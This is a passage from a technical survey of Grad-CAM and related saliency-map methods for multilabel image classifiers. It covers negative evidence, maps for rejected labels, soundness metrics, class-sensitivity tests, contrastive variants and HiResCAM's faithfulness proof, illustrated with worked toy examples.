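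Another reason is that the ReLU removes negative evidence. A "wolf" node with weights 1.2, −3 and 0.5 has the map 5.8, 1, 0, −12 before the ReLU. The ReLU sets the −12 to zero, so on a common scale the wolf map looks brighter than the dog map, even though the wolf probability is only 0.21. In networks such as VGG-16, the unscaled values need not add up to the logit even without the ReLU.

### Evidence against a label

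With the factor of one quarter restored, the three values for the horse that remain after the ReLU are 0.15, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.2. The ReLU deletes the cell that contributes −1, and that cell is why the classifier rejected the label. The standard map therefore does not show users why a label is missing.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a way to recover this evidence, which they call a counterfactual explanation. The program reverses the sign of the gradient, so every channel weight changes sign, and then computes the map as before:

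$$L^{c,\text{neg}}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(-\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

The result shows the cells whose negative values the ordinary map sets to zero. For "horse", it is blank except in the bottom right corner, where the cat is. Selvaraju and colleagues say that removing what lies in such regions would make the network more confident in the label. In the example, setting the cat channel to zero raises the horse logit from −0.8 to 0.2 and the probability from 0.31 to 0.55, so the classifier would now report a horse.

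The example network is linear after the feature maps, so the predicted effect of covering the region is exact. In a deeper network, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so a user would have to cover the region and run the classifier again to check the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the method with maps for "cat" and "dog" on one photograph, but they do not measure how often such predictions are correct.

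Negated maps, like ordinary ones, can mislead when each is scaled separately. The dog map is also negative in the cat's corner, at −2 compared with −4 in the horse map. Scaled separately, the negated maps for "dog" and "horse" would be identical, although the cat prevented only one of the labels. It is simpler to skip the ReLU and draw the signed map in two colors, one for evidence in favor and one for evidence against, with white at zero. The ReLU helps to locate objects, but it removes the evidence against a label, which is the most important part of the map for explaining why the label was rejected.

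Some later methods apply a ReLU earlier in the calculation, which can distort the map more. LayerCAM, for example, discards negative gradients before it adds up the channels. In the top left cell of the cat map, the dog channel contributes −2 and the sofa channel 1, for a total of −1. Without the negative term, the total is 1, and the cat map highlights the dog. Cai argues on similar grounds that the ReLU should come after the sum, so that positive and negative contributions can cancel first.

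Even a signed map cannot show evidence that is missing from the picture. A classifier may reject "bicycle" because no channel responded to wheels, but a channel that is zero everywhere adds nothing to the map. The map would then be blank or contain only weak, irrelevant values, which scaling would stretch to full brightness.

### Labels the classifier rejects

Selvaraju and colleagues made an adversarial version of a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, with changes too small for people to notice, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$, and that of "tiger cat" fell to $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. The Grad-CAM maps for these two rejected labels still located the dog and the cat.

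The Grad-CAM paper interprets the result as robustness to adversarial noise, which is right in the sense that the method still found the animals in a manipulated image. But the case also shows that a map can look convincing when the classifier has all but ruled out its label, and this matters more to someone checking the classifier's output. A user who saw only the boxer map would not know that the network had classified the picture as an airliner.

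The case is less paradoxical than it looks, because a label's softmax probability can be tiny even when its own logit is not low. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and a ratio of about $10^{-20}$ corresponds to a difference of about 46. The attack may have lowered the boxer's logit, raised the airliner's, or both. If it worked mainly by raising the airliner's logit, much of the evidence for the dog could have survived in the feature maps, and a map computed from the boxer's logit would show it. A sigmoid node with the same probability would leave less room for this explanation, because its own logit would have to be about −46. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps only for the two animals, so their example doesn't show what a map for "airliner" would have highlighted.

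A contrastive score would behave differently for rejected labels. If the classifier in the dog, cat and horse example used softmax, "horse" would have a probability of 0.08, and the map computed from that probability would be negative or zero in every cell, so it would be blank after the ReLU. A blank map seems right for a rejected label, but it is not guaranteed. If there are no biases, the cells for the least probable label must sum to a negative number before the ReLU, but individual cells can still be positive.

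Cai proposes testing saliency methods by visually inspecting their maps for labels the classifier rejects. For the photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat, ResNet-18 ranked "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, as the least likely class, and Cai argues that a good map for the orchid should not focus on either animal.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested rejected labels on a larger scale with a modified version of the pointing game. The original game uses maps only for labels known to be in the picture and counts a hit if a map's highest point falls on an object of that kind. The modified version computes maps for the classifier's five highest-scoring labels and rejects a label if its map's maximum is below a threshold. Rejecting an absent label also counts as a hit. With a GoogLeNet fine-tuned on COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent, against 60.30 percent for c-MWP, an earlier contrastive method.

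The result suggests that the maximum of an unscaled map contains some information about whether the object is present. Dividing each map by its own maximum removes this information, because every map that isn't blank then peaks at 1.

The percentage is hard to interpret, though, because it combines pointing to present labels with rejecting absent ones. If a picture contains two of the labels, at least three of the top five are absent, and a method that rejected everything would score at least 60 percent on that picture. The comparison also lacks the obvious baseline of rejecting labels by their logit or probability. The classifier already computes these scores, and if they separate present from absent labels better than the map's maximum does, there is no need to judge presence from the map.

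### Completeness and soundness

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) borrow the terms "completeness" and "soundness" from logic to formalize the idea that a map should be convincing only when its label has a high score. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove false ones. In their analogy, the statement is that the network assigns label $a$ to image $x$, the probability $f(x,a)$ is its degree of truth, and the heatmap is the proof.

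To grade the proof, they keep only the pixels with the highest values in the heatmap, turn the rest gray, and record the network's probability for the label. They repeat this for every possible number of retained pixels and take the average, $g(x,a)$. The method is $\alpha$-complete and $\beta$-sound for that image and label if

$$\alpha\, f(x,a) \;\le\; g(x,a) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, f(x,a)$$

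Completeness and soundness are both at most 1, and higher is better. Low completeness means the highlighted pixels cannot reproduce a high score. Low soundness means they produce a high score that the whole image did not. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the lowest value over all labels, so a method has to produce reasonable maps for unlikely labels too.

In one example, a network gave a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". One saliency method's map reached an average probability of 0.70 for "desk", so its completeness was perfect. But its map for "desktop computer" reached 0.29, more than twice the network's own probability, so its soundness was below one half. In a more extreme case, the network gave a picture of a bird a probability of at most $10^{-5}$ for "frog". The researchers found a mask that raised the average for "frog" to about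 0.71, partly because the shape of the gray area can influence the network.

Gupta and colleagues define these measures for classifiers that give each image one label and leave the extension to several labels for future work. The formulas also work for several labels, because they use only one label's probability at a time. In the dog, cat and horse example, they identify the misleading map. This calculation treats each cell as a pixel, gives gray cells no activation, and adds the cells in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, which agrees with both maps.

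| Label | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells | Average | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| horse | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The score for "horse" is above the threshold until the cat is included in the image, and then it falls below. The map for "horse" therefore supports a label that the classifier rejected, which is why its soundness score is lower.

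The map itself may not be flawed. It shows the positive evidence for "horse", which is all that Grad-CAM with a ReLU is meant to show, and any such map will have low soundness when the evidence against the label lies elsewhere. A multilabel definition of soundness would have to specify whether to penalize this. It would also need a rule for labels that share a region, since a mask that shows a rider on a horse should support both "person" and "horse".

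Another weakness is that a method can gain soundness by ignoring the label. One method that Gupta and colleagues tested computes a mask for the top label and returns it for every other label. It tied for the best worst-case soundness, at 0.84. To detect this, they also measured completeness on the incorrect labels alone, where the method did badly. Their main comparison did not include Grad-CAM, so it does not measure how sound per-node maps are in practice.

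### Several labels in one picture

A program can merge the per-label maps into one image. In *FM-G-CAM*, Rammuni Silva and Bird (2023) compute a map for each of the highest-scoring classes, usually three to five, without applying the ReLU. At each cell, they keep only the highest class value and set the others to zero. They then divide all the values by a single number, the square root of the sum of their squares, apply the ReLU, and draw each class in its own color.

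For the dog, cat and horse, the top left cell takes the dog's color with a value of 0.76, the bottom right takes the cat's color with 0.61, and the misleading horse map disappears. Dividing all the maps by the same number preserves their relative brightness, an improvement over scaling each map separately.

Whenever two labels rely on the same region, the merged map shows only one of them. At the empty end of the sofa, for example, dog and cat tie at 0.15 each. If the dog's weight for the sofa were 0.51 instead of 0.5, the merged map would mark that cell as dog, with no sign that the cat score relied on it almost as much. Adding the wolf from the earlier example would cause a different problem. Its value in the top left cell is higher than the dog's, so the map would replace a label that the classifier assigned with one that it rejected.

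Rammuni Silva and Bird show a photograph where the separate Grad-CAM maps for the top four classes look alike but the merged map has two distinct regions, which they count as an advantage. But merging the maps by keeping only the highest value can turn a tiny difference between nearly equal maps into a sharp border, so the two regions may come more from the merging than from the network.

They also suggest that the merged map can replace all the separate ones, but they support this only with example chest X-rays, without measurements, and admit that making weak activations more visible sometimes adds noise. The suggestion is especially doubtful for X-rays, where two findings can occupy the same part of a lung. A merged map can serve as an overview if it includes only labels above the threshold, but checking the evidence for any one label requires that label's own map.

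## Whether maps for different labels differ

Class sensitivity is how much a saliency map changes when it is computed for a different label on the same image. If a classifier reports both a dog and a cat, two identical maps can't show an engineer what distinguishes the evidence for one label from the evidence for the other. But a classifier can use the same part of an image for two labels, and then their maps should overlap. Tests of class sensitivity are therefore most informative when the experimenter knows that the evidence for each label is in a different part of the image.

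### Why maps overlap

All the per-node maps of an image are built from the same feature maps. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the maps for labels $c$ and $d$ differ, before the ReLU, by

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k - \sum_k \alpha_k^d A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k (w_k^c - w_k^d)\,A_{ij}^k$$

A channel adds to this difference only if it is active in the cell and its weights for the two labels differ.

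In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) took classifiers for look-alike classes, such as bird species and car models, and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of class weight vectors. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was low, but each class had weights similar to those of a few other classes. On a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the Grad-CAM map for the correct species was nearly identical to the map for the grandala, another blue bird, because the blue body raised both logits.

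Maps can also look alike when the weights are only moderately similar. In the dog, cat and horse example, the weight vectors for "dog" and "horse" have a cosine similarity of 0.53, yet their scaled maps are almost the same. Outside the cat's corner, only the dog and sofa channels are active, and the ReLU sets the cat's corner to zero in both maps. A label absent from the picture often has no active channels of its own, so its map can only highlight the objects that are there.

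The coarse grid adds to the overlap. On a 7 × 7 grid, a cyclist and a bicycle occupy many of the same cells, and channel weights cannot separate two objects inside one cell. Enlarging the map then spreads each cell's value into its neighbors.

Training does little to prevent maps for different labels from overlapping. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) uses the term "inter-class blurring" for maps of one type of brain lesion that are active on pixels belonging to another type. It attributes the problem to training with image-level labels, which don't constrain where each map may be active. Binary cross-entropy penalizes wrong predictions, and a classifier can predict every label correctly even when its maps overlap heavily.

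### A study with human viewers

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they tested whether people could tell which category a saliency picture was made for. They fine-tuned VGG-16 and AlexNet on Pascal VOC 2007 and chose validation images with exactly two annotated categories. They made a picture for each category with each of four saliency methods, then asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two categories it depicted. The 90 image-category pairs produced 360 pictures, each of which received nine ratings.

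The four methods Selvaraju and colleagues tested did not include plain Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation traces the score back to the pixels, discarding negative gradients. Its pictures are sharp but look nearly the same for every label. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such a picture, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap. The other two methods were Deconvolution, which is a similar pixel-level method, and Deconvolution multiplied by the heatmap.

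Workers identified the right category in 61.23 percent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44 percent with Guided Backpropagation alone. Adding the Grad-CAM heatmap to Deconvolution also raised the result, from 53.33 percent to 61.23 percent. Since only the heatmap was added in each case, these gains are good evidence that it carries information about the label.

The effect was modest. Even with the best method, workers chose the wrong category in almost four cases out of ten, compared with five out of ten for guessing. The study is also weak evidence of how people read a plain heatmap, because workers could recognize fur or a wheel in the fine lines of a Guided Grad-CAM picture, whereas a plain heatmap is a colored patch over a photograph in which both objects remain visible.

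### Overlap between the two highest-scoring classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how much the maps for each image's two highest-scoring classes overlapped. They kept the top 5 percent of pixels in each map and calculated what share of those pixels the two maps had in common. Two random selections of that size would share 5 percent of their pixels on average.

They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. A method passed if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed that the median overlap was below 50 percent. This standard is lenient, because a method can pass even when nearly half of the highlighted pixels stay the same.

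The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. A value below 0.05 is a pass. Because the test is one-sided, a value near 1 means that the overlaps tended to be above one half rather than below it.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
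| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks. On DenseNet, it passed at the last convolution but failed at the final normalization layer. Williamson and colleagues attribute the pass to a small set of highly selective channels, fewer than 20 of which were active for a typical class. But the last convolution outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that DenseNet-201 pools before its linear layer, so a map drawn from it covers a small part of the logit. The normalization layer carries all 1,920. The pass at the convolution is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM separates classes on DenseNet.

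The study also used CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, but presents those results only for DenseNet. Every method passed on all five DenseNet networks, each trained from a different random starting point.

These overlaps are hard to apply to multilabel classifiers, because each image had a single label. The runner-up for a photograph of a terrier is often another breed of dog, and both scores depend on the same animal. Faithful maps for the two breeds should overlap, so a failed test does not prove the method is at fault. Williamson and colleagues argue that maps for unrelated classes such as "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle", but their test treats all pairs alike. They limit their claims to single-label classification.

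The 5 percent cutoff also matters because it keeps only about two and a half cells of a ResNet's 7 × 7 grid, so the test compares little more than the peaks of the two maps. If we keep one cell per map in the four-cell example, the map for "dog" has no overlap with the map for "cat", which is also in the picture, and overlaps completely with the map for "horse", which is not. Multilabel classifiers could do considerably better than the table suggests on pairs of labels that are both present, and no better on rejected labels.

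### Pictures joined into a mosaic

A mosaic gives the experimenter more control. The experimenter joins several single-label pictures into one image, computes a map for each label, and checks how much of it stays in the right tile. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2 × 2 mosaics of ImageNet pictures that VGG-11 or ResNet-18 had each classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. In the basic version, called the grid pointing game, the four pictures have different labels. The score for tile $x_i$ is its share of the map's positive values:

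$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.25. The dog map from the earlier example, with values 5, 1, 0 and 0 after the ReLU, would score 5/6 for the top left corner.

Grad-CAM did well in this test when Rao and colleagues computed the map from the last convolutional layer, and poorly at early layers. Two pixel-level methods that did badly on the input image came close to Grad-CAM when applied to the last layer. This suggests that the good separation comes more from the deep feature maps than from how Grad-CAM weights them.

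The basic mosaic is flawed because the network still pools evidence from all four tiles. In one mosaic with two breeds of dog, covering parts of one dog changed the score for the other. A map that marks both dogs then loses points even though it correctly shows what the network used. Rao and colleagues found that in many apparent failures, the map highlighted features in other tiles that the network might have used.

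To remove the ambiguity, they built a version in which each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own output layers, so no tile can affect another tile's score. They placed pictures of the same class in the top left and bottom right, and the Grad-CAM map for the top left score marked both.

Suppose a 2×2 dog channel has the values 4, 0, 0, 4, where each 4 marks a dog, and the logit depends only on the top left cell, with a weight of 1. The gradient is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.25 and gets 1, 0, 0, 1. Because of the averaging, the map highlights both dogs equally, although the second had no influence on the logit. LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for each cell and gets 4, 0, 0, 0. Rao and colleagues confirm that LayerCAM did not make this error.

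This failure can occur in networks such as VGG-16, whose fully connected layers can treat the same pattern differently in different places. It does not occur in networks with global average pooling, where both dogs would raise the logit equally and Grad-CAM would be right to mark them both.

Other papers vary the design. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) introduces a mosaic score called Focus and applies it to six methods, including Grad-CAM computed from logits at the last convolutional layer. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends this score with mosaics of two pictures from the target class and two from other classes. It counts positive values on the target pictures as true positives, positive values on the others as false positives, and negative values on the target pictures as false negatives. The ReLU in standard Grad-CAM removes negative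 values, so only the map's precision is informative. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) keeps the disconnected mosaics and describes them as stricter than the ordinary kind.

Mosaics are still easier than ordinary multilabel photographs because their objects never touch or overlap, and each has its own background. A real photograph might show a person on a motorbike in front of a parked car, and these objects may have appeared together many times in the training images. A good mosaic score shows that Grad-CAM can separate labels whose evidence is far apart, but not whether it can do so when objects touch, overlap or often appear together.

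### A benchmark on multilabel photographs

David and colleagues tested CAM methods on multilabel classifiers and images. They trained a ResNet-101 on each of four datasets: two editions of Pascal VOC, COCO, and a set of Amazon satellite images with 17 labels. For VOC 2007 they also trained an EfficientNet-B6 and a version of VGG-16 with global average pooling. All the networks end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so the results for CAM also hold for Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

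They multiplied each image by the map for one label, so that bright regions stayed visible and the rest turned dark, and ran the classifier again. They also did the reverse and darkened the highlighted region. If a label's score is $Y$ on the original image and $Y'$ on the altered one, the relative drop is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; Y - Y')}{Y}$$

A score that rises counts as a drop of zero. Four of the five measures average this drop, but two have misleading names. "Average retention" is the drop when the label's own region is hidden, so 16 percent means the label lost 16 percent of its score.

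| Measure | Altered image | What it measures | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in confidence | only the label's region kept | how often the label's score rises | high |
| Average drop | only the label's region kept | drop in the label's own score | low |
| Average drop of others | only the label's region kept | drop in the scores of the other labels in the picture | high |
| Average retention | the label's region hidden | drop in the label's own score | high |
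| Average retention of others | the label's region hidden | drop in the scores of the other labels in the picture | low |

David and colleagues computed each measure for every label and then averaged over the labels, so that common labels such as "person" would not dominate the average. The next table gives the results for ResNet-101 on VOC 2007, in percent. MinMax-CAM, their own method, subtracts the weights of the other labels in the picture.

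| Measure | CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | MinMax-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in confidence | 27.68 | 31.03 | 40.76 | 26.61 |
| Average drop | 25.24 | 17.90 | 10.79 | 32.58 |
| Average drop of others | 32.73 | 12.48 | 14.72 | 44.03 |
| Average retention | 16.54 | 14.04 | 14.94 | 14.27 |
| Average retention of others | 2.44 | 3.94 | 3.43 | 1.28 |

The average drop of others is the most direct measure of class sensitivity in this table. When only the region for one label remained, the other labels lost about a third of their scores with CAM, and much less with Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. On COCO, the average drops were 51.49 percent for CAM, 20.59 for Grad-CAM++, 24.45 for Score-CAM and 68.04 for MinMax-CAM. On every dataset and network tested, CAM did better than the later Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM but worse than MinMax-CAM.

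Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM look better on average drop, a common measure in single-label research, because their maps cover more of the picture. A larger map preserves more of the label's score, and a map that covered everything would have an average drop of zero. The extra area is mostly background when the picture has one object, but it can include other objects when there are several. A good record on single-label benchmarks is therefore a poor reason to choose a method for a multilabel classifier.

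The average drop of others has the opposite bias. An empty map would turn the picture black, and the other labels would probably lose nearly all their scores, so one has to check that a method does not gain on this measure simply by highlighting less. MinMax-CAM scores 11.3 points better than CAM on the average drop of others but 7.3 points worse on average drop, so part of the improvement comes from removing parts of the image that the label itself relied on.

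The surviving score is also an unreliable measure of how much of the other objects remained visible, so CAM's result doesn't mean that two thirds of them did. Some of the score may come from pixels that the map dimmed without removing, or from the labeled object itself, if the classifier has learned that a dining table is evidence for chairs. Masked pictures also look unlike anything in the training data, which can change the scores unpredictably. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because these problems affect every method.

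David and colleagues also combine average drop and average retention of others into a single score, their harmonic mean, for which lower is better. Score-CAM narrowly leads on ResNet-101 with 2.20, but the harmonic mean of its two entries in the table is about 5.2. Averaging over labels can lower the result, but for the other methods the reported score is within one point of the harmonic mean of the table entries. Score-CAM's 2.20 may therefore be an error, and it may not actually lead.

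### Contrastive maps

MinMax-CAM computes a contrastive map for each label in the picture. If $N_x$ is the set of the other labels present, it replaces the logit $z_c$ by

$$J_c = z_c - \frac{1}{|N_x|}\sum_{n \in N_x} z_n$$

and then proceeds exactly like Grad-CAM. With global average pooling, this means subtracting the average weight vector of the other labels from the label's own. For a new photograph, the user would have to take the other labels from the classifier's predictions, and one false prediction would change the maps of all the correct ones.

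In the dog and cat example, using the dog score minus the cat score gives weights of 1.5, −1.5 and 0 on the dog, cat and sofa channels. The map before the ReLU is 6, 0, 0, −6, which is proportional to the earlier map for a softmax probability. After the ReLU, only the top left cell is nonzero.

The subtraction also adds evidence against "cat" to the dog map. Of the 6 in the top left cell, 4 comes from the dog channel's support for "dog" and 2 from the same channel's evidence against "cat". Both contributions highlight the dog, so this causes no problem here. But if a channel for grass had a weight of 0 for "dog" and −0.5 for "cat", the difference would be +0.5, and the dog map would highlight grass even though the grass channel doesn't support "dog".

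David and colleagues noticed such leftovers and proposed a variant, D-MinMax-CAM, that handles positive and negative weights separately:

$$\alpha_k^c = \max(0, w_k^c) - \frac{1}{|N_x|}\max\Big(0, \sum_{n \in N_x} w_k^n\Big) + \frac{1}{|C_x|}\min\Big(0, \sum_{i \in C_x} w_k^i\Big)$$

Here $C_x$ contains all the labels present, and the last term suppresses channels whose net effect on those labels is negative. The grass channel gets a weight of −0.25 and no longer shows up in the map. On VOC 2007 with ResNet-101, this variant raised the average drop of others slightly further, to 46.49 percent, but its average drop also rose, to 39.25 percent.

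Finer-CAM compares a class with others that resemble it, whether or not they are in the picture. Its channel weights are

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

where $d$ is the similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. At $\gamma = 0$ the result is ordinary Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default and average the weights over the three most similar classes. As Eshghi and colleagues point out, this changes what the map explains, and the rest of the method stays the same. For the blue grosbeak, the comparison with the grandala moved the highlight from the blue body to the wings, where the two species differ.

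Subtracting two finished heatmaps instead gives a different result, because the ReLU has already removed the negative values. Scaling the maps adds further error. In the example, the empty end of the sofa has a brightness of 0.2 in the scaled dog map and 0.25 in the scaled cat map. Cat minus dog leaves 0.05 there, although the sofa contributed equally to both logits. Zhang and colleagues show that subtracting finished maps produces noisy pictures and recommend combining the weights first.

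The measurements modestly favor Finer-CAM over Grad-CAM. On a set of 200 bird species, the share of the map inside the bird's bounding box rose from 0.582 with Grad-CAM to 0.629 with Finer-CAM. Covering the top 5 percent of pixels reduced confidence in the correct class by 0.101 more than in its closest rival with Grad-CAM, and by 0.112 more with Finer-CAM. However, this second measure tests for exactly what Finer-CAM is designed to find, and a standard deletion test that tracks only the correct class showed almost no difference between the methods. All the pictures had a single label.

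CASE uses a projection. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, and removes from the target's gradient whatever points in the direction of that average:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

Here $\gamma_u$ is the target's gradient and $\bar\gamma$ is the average (the published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator). A class whose gradient is almost parallel to the average would get a nearly blank map, but Williamson and colleagues found no such case among 4,774 maps.

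A method could pass their overlap test by marking random pixels, so they also needed to check whether the highlighted pixels influence the score. Covering those pixels lowered confidence about as much with CASE as with Grad-CAM on all four networks. CASE thus produced more distinct maps without a measurable loss on this check.

The projection suits classes with similar gradients, but labels that appear together in a photograph may not have similar gradients. In the example, the dog and cat weight vectors point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.5, so the formula adds half of the cat's weights to the dog's. The resulting weights are 0.75, 0 and 0.75, which make the sofa brighter than in the ordinary map. The next table compares the methods, with "cat" as the only contrast class and all values taken before the ReLU.

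| Map for "dog" | Weights (dog, cat, sofa) | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| MinMax-CAM | 1.5, −1.5, 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| D-MinMax-CAM | 1, −1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | 1.3, −1.1, 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −4.4 |
| CASE | 0.75, 0, 0.75 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that a multilabel version of CASE would need a new definition of the contrast. MinMax-CAM and its variant are the only methods in the table designed for images with several labels.

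### Chairs and monitors

MinMax-CAM assumes that two labels do not depend on the same visual pattern in the same place. David and colleagues show a VOC 2007 photograph where this fails. Television monitors often appear with chairs in this dataset, so the network may learn to treat a chair as evidence for a monitor. The regions that support the two labels then overlap, and the subtraction ruins the map.

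Suppose the "chair" node has a weight of 0.7 on a chair channel and 0 on a screen channel, and the "tv monitor" node has weights of 0.8 and 1 on the same channels. Subtracting the monitor weights from the chair weights gives −0.1 and −1, so the contrastive map for "chair" is blank after the ReLU, even though the "chair" node based its score entirely on the chair channel.

As a remedy, David and colleagues change the classifier. During training, they multiply each weight by a softmax taken over the labels:

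$$W_r = W \circ \mathrm{softmax}(W)$$

For each channel, the label with the largest weight keeps most of it, while the other labels' weights shrink toward zero and negative weights nearly vanish. In the finished dog and cat classifier, the formula would change the dog channel's weights from 1 and −0.5 to about 0.82 and −0.09, and the sofa channel's from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.25. It would reduce the shared evidence but not eliminate it, because the sofa channel has the same weight for both labels.

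In the trained networks, the labels' weight vectors became much less correlated, and labels shared fewer of their ten most important channels. The maps for the chair and monitor photograph no longer coincided. Classification improved slightly on both VOC editions and the satellite images. On the VOC 2007 test set, for example, the F1 score rose from 84.26 to 85.85 percent. On COCO it fell from 75.64 to 74.23 percent.

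The effect on ordinary CAM maps was less encouraging. The average drop of others rose from 32.73 to 37.30 percent on VOC 2007, but it fell on the other three datasets, for example from 51.49 to 46.97 percent on COCO. Separating the weights evidently does not guarantee that the maps separate. Channels for different labels can still be active in the same places, and the regularization acts only on the last layer. It also requires retraining, so it cannot help someone explain an existing classifier.

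### What a contrastive map hides

A contrastive map can show which evidence distinguishes two labels when their ordinary maps look alike. This helps when a classifier confuses similar labels, or when a reader wants to know which of two neighboring objects supports which label. However, the map omits all the evidence the labels share, including evidence a developer may need to see.

Suppose the dog and cat classifier receives a photograph of the same sofa with no animals on it. The dog and cat channels are now zero, and the sofa channel still has an average of 1. Both logits are 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.62, so the classifier wrongly predicts both labels. The ordinary map for either label highlights the sofa, which shows that the sofa is causing the error. The contrastive map is blank because the sofa supports both labels equally.

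A label's map also depends on which other labels are in the picture. If "dog" is the only label, MinMax-CAM has nothing to subtract and returns the ordinary map, which includes the sofa. If there is also a cat on the floor, the sofa disappears from the dog map, even though the "dog" node uses it just as much. A reader comparing the two maps might think that the classifier had stopped relying on the sofa.

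It is therefore safer to show a contrastive map beside the ordinary one than to replace it. Regions that appear only in the ordinary map, such as the empty end of the sofa, may be evidence for more than one label.

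## Whether a map shows what the network used

Faithfulness is how well a map shows what the network used to compute a score. Draelos and Carin point out that nobody can draw the correct map by hand, because an annotator can outline a train but can't know which regions the network relied on. They conclude that the only way to establish faithfulness is to prove it for a given type of network. This is too strict, since experiments that change the image also provide evidence, but a proof covers every image and every label.

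Their own proof applies to a method called HiResCAM, which they propose because Grad-CAM can highlight places that did not raise the score.

### What averaging the gradient discards

Because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, its map can't show whether the network treats the same pattern differently in different places, as in the examples with fur and with two dogs. The map can even mark a cell as raising the score when that cell lowered it.

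One example is a network with one channel and a 2 × 2 grid, followed by a single linear layer that has no bias and a separate weight for each cell.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Weight at that location | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Contribution to the logit | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

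The gradient equals the weights, so its average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by that number. Only the top left cell raised the label's score, and the top right cell lowered it, yet both are equally bright in the saliency map. The bottom left cell is half as bright, although it had no effect on the score. The ReLU doesn't correct this because none of the values is negative.

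A cell's weight can change the Grad-CAM map even if the cell has no activation. If the weight at the bottom right is −2 instead of 0, the logit is still 4 and every contribution stays the same, because the feature map is 0 there. But the weights now average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank.

Draelos and Carin explain that Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's feature map by a single number. This can keep or reverse all the signs in the map, but it cannot strengthen one cell and reverse another. In a real network with hundreds of channels, the resulting errors may cancel or add up, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

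### HiResCAM

HiResCAM skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k$$

A ReLU and scaling follow as usual. In the example, the values before the ReLU are 6, −2, 0 and 0, which are the true contributions. Like Grad-CAM, the method needs a single backward pass.

The proof applies to networks in which one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. The logit of such a network is

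$$z_c = \sum_k \sum_i \sum_j w_{k,ij}^c\, A_{ij}^k + b_c$$

Each activation appears once, so its gradient is its weight $w_{k,ij}^c$. Substituting this into the HiResCAM formula gives

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_{k,ij}^c A_{ij}^k, \qquad \sum_i\sum_j H^c_{ij} = z_c - b_c$$

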